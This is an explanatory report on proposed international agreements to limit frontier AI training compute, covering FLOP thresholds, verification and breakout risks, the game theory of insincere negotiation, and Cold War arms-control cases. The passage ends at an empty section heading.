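# Political incentives and verification in agreements to pause or limit frontier AI training

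## What an agreement to limit AI training would restrict

An agreement to limit AI training would commit governments or companies to limit the computation used to train the most capable AI models. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such agreements since 2023. As of early December 2026, no states have signed one. The drafts differ on who should sign and how long the limit should last, but nearly all of them would restrict the use of large groups of specialised chips to train a single model for weeks or months.

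### How developers train a frontier model

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them, and they start out random. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words in a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the model further, using examples of good answers and problems in subjects like mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The weights then stay fixed while the company runs the model for its users, a stage called inference.

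Frontier training means training the most capable general models of the day. Nobody can predict exactly what such a run will produce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this uncertainty as a reason to set limits low, since no one knows what scale of training would reach a dangerous level of capability.

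Training takes data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), and most proposed agreements would restrict compute. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that compute is easier to control because chips are physical objects that suppliers can withhold and inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Frontier models also need large numbers of chips, big data centres are hard to overlook, and very few companies make the chips or own them in quantity. The Board notes that a developer can still get around such limits by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

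### What FLOP measures

The usual measure of a training run is its FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) that the chips carry out. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. For a language model, engineers estimate the total as six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

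The number of chips a training run needs is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip can perform in the time available. Nvidia's H100, a common unit of comparison, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so a developer might get 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, each chip delivers about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 chips and a run of 10²⁴ needs about 320. Twice as many chips would finish in half the time, so limiting the number of chips limits FLOP only if something also limits the time.

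Neither figure is large by the industry's standards. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI alone had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 3,200 chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations are less than 0.2% of that.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP, in a treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI. A proposal may still allow some training above its threshold. Under a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could train above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

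Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The largest training run with a public estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Where the figure comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | one chip, for a month | Miotti and Wasil's treaty |
| 10²³ | 32 | lower threshold in Bilge's treaty |
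| 10²⁴ | 320 | the ban in the MIRI draft |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | PauseAI's threshold |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 | estimate for GPT-4 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | estimate for Grok 4 |

The chips of 2022 were slower than the one in this example, so OpenAI needed more of them for GPT-4 than the table shows. A cap at 10²⁵ operations would have ruled out GPT-4. Grok 4 used 50 times as many operations as that cap would allow, and 500 times as many as a cap at 10²⁴ would. The lower caps would only partly return AI to its level of several years ago, because developers now get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025 and near that year's frontier, took only 4 or 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

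A fixed cap restricts less over time because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. This is why most drafts let the parties lower the cap later, and the MIRI draft also restricts research on algorithms.

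Some estimates of training compute are uncertain. The calculation is straightforward when a developer has disclosed the hardware and training time, or the size of the model and its training data. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. When its researchers tried this method on models with known figures, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Grok 4, they relied largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague.

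For many models, there is no figure for training compute. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 leaves the number blank for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These "reasoning" models do extra computation while answering, so their test scores are no longer a reliable guide to their training compute. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the capability index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025. Either the newer models used less compute or, more probably, their developers have not published enough for outsiders to tell. A government that wanted to cap training compute at today's level would therefore have no public figure to use.

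Drafters also have to decide which operations an agreement covers. Scholefield and colleagues note a dispute over whether a threshold should apply to pre-training alone or also to post-training. A larger question is whether to include experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. A cap on the size of a single run would leave most of the remaining compute unrestricted, unless the agreement included other provisions to cover it.

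### Pauses, caps and pacing

A pause halts training above some size or capability, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known call for one, the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

A cap is a standing upper limit on the computation used in a training run, usually measured in FLOP, and smaller runs remain unrestricted. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) proposes a new international agency that would agree limits on computation with the signatories, who would write them into national law. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved. A cap can overlap with a halt. The MIRI draft sets a cap in FLOP but calls it a halt and lists conditions for lifting it. One condition is a record over several years of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making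 AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly without stopping. The idea drew wide attention in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments that the Atlantic Council discussed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Because pacing need not involve a numerical limit, it is easier to promise than a cap but much harder to check. An outsider would have to know how fast the company could have developed its AI.

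All of these apply before a model exists. Rules on release or use apply afterwards, and a government can have many of them without limiting training. Thresholds in FLOP cause some confusion because lawmakers use them for both purposes. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and President Biden's 2023 executive order had one of 10²⁶, but a developer that crosses either threshold takes on extra duties, such as reporting, and may continue training. Scher and colleagues argue that controlling training is less intrusive than waiting until someone has trained a model that can do great harm merely by running, because governments would then have to control every place where it runs.

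As of early December 2026, the arrangements between the United States and China do not limit AI training. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Their wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is about exchanging views. The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That rule would cover the use of AI rather than its training, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump also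 announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them.

### Whose consent matters

The United States and China matter most to an agreement because most frontier development takes place there. Either could defeat a limit by staying out. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that an American pause without China would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without the rest of the world might last a couple of years.

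The US government also decides which American-designed chips China may buy. The best it allows is Nvidia's H200, under licence, as Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China has far less computing power than the US. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a country that is well behind can still have enough computing power to break a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which China has about 1.1 million. Many of those may be slower than an H100, but a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 3,200 chips as fast as an H100.

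A government can forbid a training run by law without the developer's consent, but developers can withhold information, since only they know in detail what their chips are computing. A second group of firms owns the data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which such firms would check that a developer had notified the authorities before letting it use a large cluster. Without these firms' cooperation, a government would have to place its own people in the data centres.

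Chip suppliers can block the growth of computing power outside an agreement. The supply chain is narrow, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of those chips. The special memory these chips need comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The governments that host these firms therefore matter too, and Aguirre would include every country with advanced chip manufacturing in the negotiations, alongside the United States and China.

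Suppliers can do little about chips they have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands of existing chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Export restrictions also fail to stop some shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

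### Verification and breakout

Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping its promise. It is separate from enforcement, which is how the parties respond to a breach. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, each side would want to be sure that nobody on the other's territory had trained a model on 3,200 fast chips for three months, or on 32,000 for nine days, which is a demanding standard. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster could break the cap in three months at about a third of that size.

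Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and gaining a decisive lead before the other parties can respond. The danger depends on how long this takes. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do the work of 23 GPT-4 runs in a month. That is about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, the site would pass a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 hours and reach the scale of Grok 4 in about a month. In practice, breakout would take longer, because a developer that had kept to the cap would have no recent experience of large runs and would need to experiment first.

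Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the world's AI chips may let a country break out of the agreement too quickly. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing models. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a cap on training would leave most of it running lawfully in data centres. The data centres' owners could switch many of those chips to training.

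## Why a government might negotiate for limits it does not want

The danger of breakout gives a government an honest reason to be wary of a cap on AI training. But a government that has decided against any cap may still propose one or join talks. Political scientists have studied this behaviour in other fields, mostly war, nuclear weapons and domestic politics.

### What makes a negotiation insincere

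Insincere negotiation means taking part in talks, or making a proposal, while preferring that no agreement result. In *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min applies the term to talks that a party uses mainly for some other purpose. The term describes a party's intentions, so talks can be sincere and still fail, as they often do. It applies to a single round of talks, so the same government can be sincere in one round and insincere in another. In July 1919, during their war, Poland and Soviet Russia held talks that failed, and their delegates arranged to meet again in secret. Min takes the secrecy as a sign that both wanted a compromise. When they met in Minsk thirteen months later, during the battle for Warsaw, each side made demands that it expected the other to reject, because it wanted to see how the battle would turn out.

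A government does not want limits, in the sense used here, if it prefers no agreement to every agreement that the other side might realistically accept. The definition covers only realistic agreements because almost any government would sign a treaty under which only its rival had to stop training. *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) similarly describes "false negotiators" as people who expect to do better without a deal than with anything now on offer.

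Several kinds of honest behaviour look similar from outside. A hard bargainer, for example, wants a deal but holds out for a better one. Min imagines an artist who would sell a painting for $500 but turns down $750 because she expects to find a buyer at $1,000. If she doesn't find one, she will take a lower price. A government may likewise reject a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP that it could accept, because it hopes to get 10²⁶.

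Some governments would limit training only if their rivals did too. They refuse to act alone, but so does a government that wants no limit at all. Game theorists distinguish the two by the order of their preferences. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each side prefers mutual limits to an open race, although it would do best by racing while the other held back. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers the open race to mutual limits. Good verification can solve a Prisoners' Dilemma by removing the fear that the other side will cheat, but it cannot resolve Deadlock. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) uses declassified American documents to argue that the disarmament talks of 1955 were a case of Deadlock.

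A government may also seek an agreement that favours its own side. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer counts advantage as one of the three main purposes of arms control, along with disarmament and stability. States pursue it by asking for stricter limits on their adversaries than on themselves, or for limits on the weapons that help their adversaries most. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength. The country with the most AI chips might similarly propose that everyone freeze their computing power at present levels, and it would want the others to agree because the freeze would preserve its lead.

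Finally, members of a delegation may disagree. Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, a history of American nuclear diplomacy with Moscow, notes that the hardest negotiations are sometimes those between government departments and with Congress. If a foreign ministry wants a cap on training and a defence ministry does not, their delegation may make an offer one month and withdraw it the next, which looks like bad faith to the other side. Diplomats can also negotiate sincerely when their leaders do not want an agreement. Min quotes David McGaffey, an American diplomat, who believed that some negotiators had clear instructions not to reach a conclusion.

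### What talks can bring without an agreement

In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Fred Iklé called the consequences of talks that have nothing to do with reaching an agreement "side-effects". Every negotiation has side-effects, but it becomes insincere when a government takes part mainly to get them.

The most familiar side effect of negotiating is that it quiets critics at home. In a passage that Min quotes, Iklé wrote, "Governments are reluctant to refuse negotiation, no matter how unlikely or undesirable an agreement." If they refuse, they might lose the goodwill of their parliament, other governments or the public in allied countries, and these audiences may know little about what negotiating involves. A leader who faces public alarm about AI can announce talks on a cap without changing how any data centre operates.

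Talks can also reassure or restrain allies. In the early 1970s, several NATO members wanted to reduce their armies. The United States feared that it would have to make up the difference, so it suggested that the alliance negotiate troop cuts with the Soviet bloc instead. Min writes that both superpowers meant the talks to languish, and that NATO's members largely kept up their military spending during the talks.

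A government might also negotiate to delay a rival. If two governments agree to hold off on large training runs while their delegations meet, the one behind gains time to catch up without having signed anything. Even a few months could matter, given Scher and colleagues' guess that the nearest Chinese company could catch up in six months. Or a government may be waiting for a particular event, as in Glozman and colleagues' example of a country that stalls trade talks because it expects the other side to elect a softer government.

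A government might also negotiate to gather information. Negotiators learn what the other side fears and which limits it would find painful, and they may learn what it owns. If two governments exchanged lists of their data centres as a first step towards a cap and the talks then collapsed, each would still have the other's list. Gary Noesner, a former FBI negotiator whose memoir Min cites, describes using talks with hostage takers to collect information and give the police time to plan an operation.

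A party may negotiate to head off stricter limits. In one of Glozman and colleagues' examples, a company keeps talking to a regulator because it fears harsher legislation if it stops. A government that dislikes binding caps might similarly focus on talks about voluntary pacing, then argue that a cap would be premature while those talks continue.

Finally, a government can use talks to place the blame for their failure on the other side. Min draws on the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who described leaders already set on war making offers that looked reasonable but that they expected the enemy to reject. In the autumn of 1948, Israel's delegation at the United Nations helped write a resolution calling for a return to earlier military lines, even though Israeli forces were gaining ground. By Min's account, the delegation expected the Arab states to refuse and draw criticism, and they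 did.

Asking for talks can also make a government look weak. Min thinks this is an important reason why negotiations took place on only about 17% of the days in his data on wars between states. Pressure from outsiders reduces this risk because a government can say it is only responding to others' wishes, so Min expects such pressure to produce more talks, both sincere and insincere. If the same is true of AI, a burst of diplomacy after a public scare is poor evidence that governments have come to want limits.

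A government can also want both an agreement and the side effects of negotiating it. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes American leaders of the 1960s who used arms control to manage restless allies while seeking treaties they did want, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finding a side effect therefore proves little about a government's sincerity, which depends on whether it would have welcomed the other side's acceptance.

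### The joker, and when an insincere proposal pays

A government that does not want a deal takes a risk by proposing one, because the other side might accept. *The Politics of Disarmament* (Spanier and Nogee, 1962) describes how such a government can reduce this risk by writing a proposal with wide public appeal and including one clause, the "joker", meant to make the other side refuse. It can then accuse the other side of opposing the whole idea. In a proposal on AI training, the joker might be a right for foreign inspectors to enter every data centre at any time, including military ones. But an honest proposal might contain the same clause, since a government that really fears cheating will also ask for intrusive inspection.

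Some simple arithmetic shows when an insincere proposal pays. Suppose that a government does not want a cap and values having to live with one at −10. If it proposes a cap and its rival refuses, it gains +3 in credit with its public and its allies. If it proposes nothing, it gets 0. These numbers are only for illustration. Let p be the probability that the rival accepts. The expected value of making the proposal is then

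−10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 13p

Proposing the cap has a positive expected value when p, the probability that the other side accepts, is below 3/13, or about 23%. In general, if the government loses C when the proposal is accepted and gains B when it is refused, the expected value is positive when p is below B/(B + C). A government that valued the cap at −27 instead of −10, with the same gain from a refusal, should propose it only if p were below 10%.

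Staying silent may hurt a government, as Iklé's remark about reluctant governments suggests. If the public would punish it for offering nothing, making silence worth −2, proposing would be better whenever 3 − 13p was greater than −2. That raises the threshold to 5/13, or about 38%.

The joker lowers p, the chance that the rival accepts. If the rival has a 50% chance of accepting a plain cap, proposing it is worth 3 − 6.5, or −3.5. A joker that cuts the chance to 10% raises the value of the proposal to +1.7. But observers may notice the joker and blame the proposer. If this reduces the credit for a refusal from 3 to 1, the proposal is worth 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and the government would do slightly better to make no proposal. A useful joker therefore has to look reasonable to the public and still be unacceptable to the rival.

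Even at 10%, the rival accepts one time in ten, and the government is then 10 points worse off than if it had said nothing. The rival decides whether to accept, so p is not a matter of luck. It may have refused a cap last year and want one now because it has fallen behind. It may also accept because it suspects a bluff and expects the proposer to back out and take the blame. The "zero option", a 1981 American proposal to ban a class of nuclear missiles, is the best-known offer of doubtful sincerity that the other side eventually accepted.

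Now suppose the government can retract its offer, but loses r if it does. If the offer is accepted, the government will retract it whenever r is less than 10, because it would lose less by retracting than under the cap. The expected value of proposing becomes 3(1 − p) − rp, which is positive when p is below 3/(3 + r).

| Cost of retracting (r) | What the government does after a yes | Proposing pays if p is below |
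|---|---|---|
| 0 | retracts | 100% |
| 1 | retracts | 75% |
| 3 | retracts | 50% |
| 6 | retracts | 33% |
| more than 10 | accepts the cap | 23% |

Retracting an offer does a leader little damage if the offer was vague or private, or if the leader can blame a legislature for withholding its consent. It does more damage if the leader made a detailed offer in public, or if allies have already acted on it. But an offer that is easy to retract is less useful to an insincere government, because observers who know this have less reason to give the government credit for making it. A sincere government wants its rival to accept, so it loses little by making its offer hard to withdraw. A government that makes a detailed public offer on terms its rival is fairly likely to accept is therefore probably sincere, because an insincere government would expect to lose by making the same offer.

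Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, develop a fuller model of this kind for American politics, and note that leaders in international negotiations also have to appeal to audiences at home. In their model, Congress writes a bill and the president signs or vetoes it. Each knows what the other wants, but voters do not know how extreme the president is and learn about him from what he vetoes. Congress would like him to look extreme, so it sometimes writes a bill that it knows he will veto. The result is inefficient, because another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and neither worse off. This happens because voters are uninformed, not because Congress and the president misunderstand each other. Congress takes no risk in this example because it knows that p is zero, but a government that makes an offer to a foreign rival can rarely be so sure.

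### Testing for sincerity

Outsiders cannot see a government's preferences, so they have to judge by its conduct. American labour law, which requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, also judges them by conduct. Min explains that they may not refuse to meet at reasonable times, withhold relevant information or decline to sign a completed agreement. States have far fewer ways to enforce such rules on each other.

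Glozman and colleagues ran an experiment on how insincere negotiators behave. They put 38 students into pairs, with one student representing a technology company and the other a government agency. The pairs bargained by instant message over a grant for a new plant and the number of local workers the company would hire, in three 20-minute sessions over a week. In ten pairs, the company earned most by reaching a deal. In the other nine, it earned more by avoiding one, because a friendlier official was about to take over at the agency. But it had to keep negotiating until then or risk losing everything to a competitor. The researchers did not tell anyone which tactics to use.

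The false negotiators stalled. They made about half as many statements about the actual terms as the sincere negotiators did (8 against 17 on average), and they blamed outside constraints, such as invented shareholders, about seven times as often. Four of the nine false negotiators sent a representative with no power to sign, and none of the sincere ones did. But the false negotiators also talked more about cooperation (5.4 statements on average against 2.2). Their partners did not notice the difference. They were asked afterwards how far the other side had wanted no agreement at all, and they answered 2.2 on a five-point scale, against 2.0 for the partners of sincere negotiators.

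With only 19 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in what the partners noticed. It also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. Some of its other results, including slower replies and later first offers, would not pass the usual two-sided test. Professional diplomats backed by intelligence services might also notice more than students using a messaging system. Still, the experiment gives some reason not to judge sincerity by tone.

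A better test is to ask whether the proposer would go through with its own terms if the rival accepted them. This catches a government that makes an offer it does not want accepted. It fails when the terms favor the proposer so heavily that it would gladly sign them but the rival never could. Some people prefer to ask whether the proposer would accept the same terms with the roles reversed, but a sincere government can fail that test. A country with few chips may have good reasons to ask for deeper cuts from a country with many, even though it would resist those cuts if it had many chips itself.

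Concessions are another sign that a government wants a deal, but when it offers one in a proposal, it gives up nothing unless the other side accepts. Giving something up before there is a deal, for example by postponing a large training run or letting foreign experts into a data centre, is stronger evidence. Even then, one has to know which issues matter to the government. In the experiment, the false negotiators ended by demanding larger grants than the sincere ones, $333 million against $231 million on average, but made similar demands on hiring, which was worth less to them. Anyone who watched only the hiring talks would have seen nothing unusual. A government that wants a deal may also refuse to concede anything because it is afraid of looking weak.

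A third test is whether the proposer adds conditions after the other side has accepted. New conditions are a convenient way to withdraw an offer without admitting it. They can also be legitimate, because agreeing to a cap in principle leaves many details to settle, such as whether the limit covers post-training and how inspectors would count the chips. A new condition is more suspicious if the proposer could have stated it at the start, or if the proposer adds another as soon as the rival meets the first.

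Preparing to comply is perhaps the hardest sign of sincerity to fake, because it takes money and political effort. A government that expected to sign a cap on training would need a register of chips, trained inspectors and the legal power to stop a run. But a government might set up the same register only to enforce its export controls. A sincere government that thought an agreement unlikely might prepare nothing, and might even build more data centres in case the talks failed.

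### Whether motives matter

Talks can lead to an agreement even when a government does not want one, which gives some support to the view that its motives are unimportant. Glozman and colleagues point out that a false negotiator may become sincere after an unexpectedly good offer. In their experiment, two of the nine companies that stood to gain from avoiding a deal made one anyway, and two more lost everything because the agency walked out. A government can lose control of insincere talks in the same way, especially if it has made promises that would be damaging to withdraw. Its rival can exploit this by publicly accepting the offer and asking for a date to sign. Talks held for show may also produce draft texts and inspection methods that a later government can use.

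Motives still affect what the talks produce. A proposal written to provoke a refusal is a poor starting point for a treaty, since negotiators first have to remove the terms that were meant to be unacceptable. Delay matters more in AI than in many older negotiations, because developers can keep training larger models during the talks. Domestic critics who might have won a national limit may also stop pressing for one because they expect an international agreement.

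A government that signs a cap only because its bluff failed still dislikes the cap, so it has a reason to cheat. Other parties would need stronger verification to trust it than they would need with a willing partner. Weak verification also makes insincere offers more attractive. Suppose the government in the example could evade part of the cap, so that it lost 4 instead of 10 if its offer was accepted. Proposing would then be worthwhile whenever p was below 3/7, or 43%, compared with 23% under a cap it could not evade.

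## What Cold War records show about negotiators' aims

Many American papers from the Cold War are now open to historians, who can compare what officials said in public about arms control with what they told each other in private. One exchange from 1954 is an unusually clear example of insincere negotiation. An official speaking for Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, suggested to the US State Department that the West could propose a moratorium on nuclear tests for its propaganda value, with no risk that the Soviet Union would accept. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, decided in November not to make the proposal. Most of the cases that follow are harder to judge, because different people in the same government wanted different things.

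### The Soviet offer of May 1955

In June 1954, Britain and France proposed to cut armies and abolish nuclear weapons in stages, and the United States supported the plan. On 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union accepted much of it. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, Soviet diplomats said they had agreed to troop levels of 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The Soviets also offered international control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields, but admitted that inspectors could not be sure of finding hidden nuclear weapons. In return, they asked for military bases on foreign soil to be closed, which the United States was unlikely to grant. *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), a 12-page pamphlet published in New York, printed the full text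 for the American public.

The American delegate welcomed the offer, but much of the US government did not want an agreement of this kind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) had already told the defence secretary that any agreement they could expect to get from Moscow would seriously harm American security. On 26 May 1955 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, recommended that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower largely agreed with him. The president also warned that if the Russians learned what his officials were considering, they would make it their minimum position and press for more.

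In July Eisenhower made a new proposal, Open Skies, under which the two countries would photograph each other's territory from the air and exchange plans of their military installations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded it as a licence to spy. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation between great powers, classes the proposal as a failure.

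Publicly, the Americans still sounded hopeful about the older talks. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) records that in late August Stassen promised a Soviet diplomat "concrete and practical work" towards reducing armaments. In *Statement by the President Concerning New York Meeting*, Eisenhower (1955) said he trusted that the talks could produce practical results. In early September Stassen announced that the United States was placing a "reservation" on its earlier positions, including the troop levels that the Soviets had accepted in May, saying that the country needed to study inspection first.

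Most of the pressure on Washington came from allies and from the United Nations, where other governments wanted progress. In December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to Eisenhower's plan. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, Henry Cabot Lodge told Stassen that the resolution won so many votes partly because it linked Open Skies to limited disarmament. He wrote that this link had nullified the Soviet argument that the United States cared only about inspection. Lodge wanted Stassen to lift the reservation, which he considered clumsy and damaging, and added that "we can get the same results" without it. In a State Department record of a conversation with Stassen, an official said more bluntly that the United States could not go on much longer "pretending that we were for reduction of armament".

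The reservation still had a legitimate justification. No method of inspection could find a few dozen hidden bombs, and a country that kept them would have an enormous advantage over one that had destroyed its own. But the United States kept the offer open until Moscow accepted most of it, then declined to go through with its own terms, which is strong evidence against its sincerity.

The inspection Washington had in mind was also very large. Stassen's staff suggested that ground observers might number 20,000 to 30,000. Lodge pointed out that some governments had supported the American plan because they thought it would intrude less on sovereignty than earlier schemes, and he asked whether the Defense Department could reduce the number.

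Evangelista, who classes the 1955 talks as a Deadlock, relies partly on a memorandum from the defence secretary, Charles Wilson. Officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982 and released it in full only in 1989, so earlier historians had to judge American motives without it. Soviet motives are less clear. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Decade Under Khrushchev 1954-1964*, write that Soviet policy oscillated in the months before the May offer. Moscow accepted the Anglo-French principles in September 1954, then moved away from them in February. United Nations records (1956) include a Western delegate's complaint that the Soviets had since abandoned parts of the May offer as well. But Khrushchev had reasons to want smaller armies, and in August 1955 he announced a cut of 640,000 troops without waiting for a treaty.

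### Missile defence and the first strategic arms talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. President Nixon signed both, although he had come to office wanting more missile defence and had doubts about the freeze.

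The idea of limiting missile defences came from Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, whose reasons had as much to do with Congress as with the Soviet Union. Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and a large social programme, and he did not want to pay for an arms race in ABM systems too. But he feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. As John Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an agreement with Moscow would let him avoid the expense without looking weak.

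Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics and computing would eventually give the United States much better missile defences than the Soviets could build. They wanted a 12-site system called Safeguard. In August 1969, at the height of the protests over Vietnam, funding for its first phase survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest. If the United States could build only two sites, they preferred a treaty that held the Soviets to two as well. The State Department also wanted low limits, but because it thought missile defences made nuclear war more likely. In April 1970 the two camps agreed to offer Moscow a limit of one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted in principle at once.

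Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites if they defended missile fields in the Midwest, so in 1971 the Defense Department began asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. American negotiators later reduced the request to two for one. The Pentagon then proposed that the United States have thousands of small interceptors while the Soviets kept only their base around Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected that proposal because they believed the Soviets would accept only equality. The treaty allowed each country two sites.

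Laird and Packard had wanted the first deal when they thought Congress would give them nothing better, and wanted a different one when Congress seemed more generous. But to the Soviets, it must have looked very much as if the US government was adding conditions to get out of an offer it had never meant. A change in what a legislature will fund can therefore look like bad faith to other countries.

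The same officials cared more about continuing to develop ABM technology than about verification. Laird and Packard preferred a treaty that allowed some testing, although a complete ban would have made Soviet cheating easier to detect, since any test of a component would have been a violation. Their allies in the administration also insisted on a clause that let either side withdraw, which the United States used to leave the treaty in 2002.

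Cameron gives more weight to Nixon's political troubles. By late 1970 the president had little to show for his policy on Vietnam or his approach to China and needed a success, so the White House sped up the arms talks. The interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 launchers for land-based missiles and the United States just over 1,050. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts but thought he could get nothing better while Congress opposed new weapons. In public he told Congress that the agreements had "enhanced the security of both nations", and he campaigned for re-election on them. He also went ahead with weapons that the agreements did not limit, including a new submarine missile, a new bomber and missiles that carried several warheads each. These programmes helped him win over conservatives and the Pentagon.

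The economist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control negotiators had gone wrong by arguing over numbers of weapons and leaving technology unrestricted. Cameron replies that a stable nuclear balance was not the only aim, and that allies found it easier to trust a United States that kept a technical lead. Maurer puts more emphasis on officials who hoped to use the treaty to gain an advantage over the Soviets. The two historians agree on most of the facts. Nixon wanted limits because he expected to do worse without them, and neither historian portrays him as wanting the talks to fail.

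### Troop talks and Senator Mansfield

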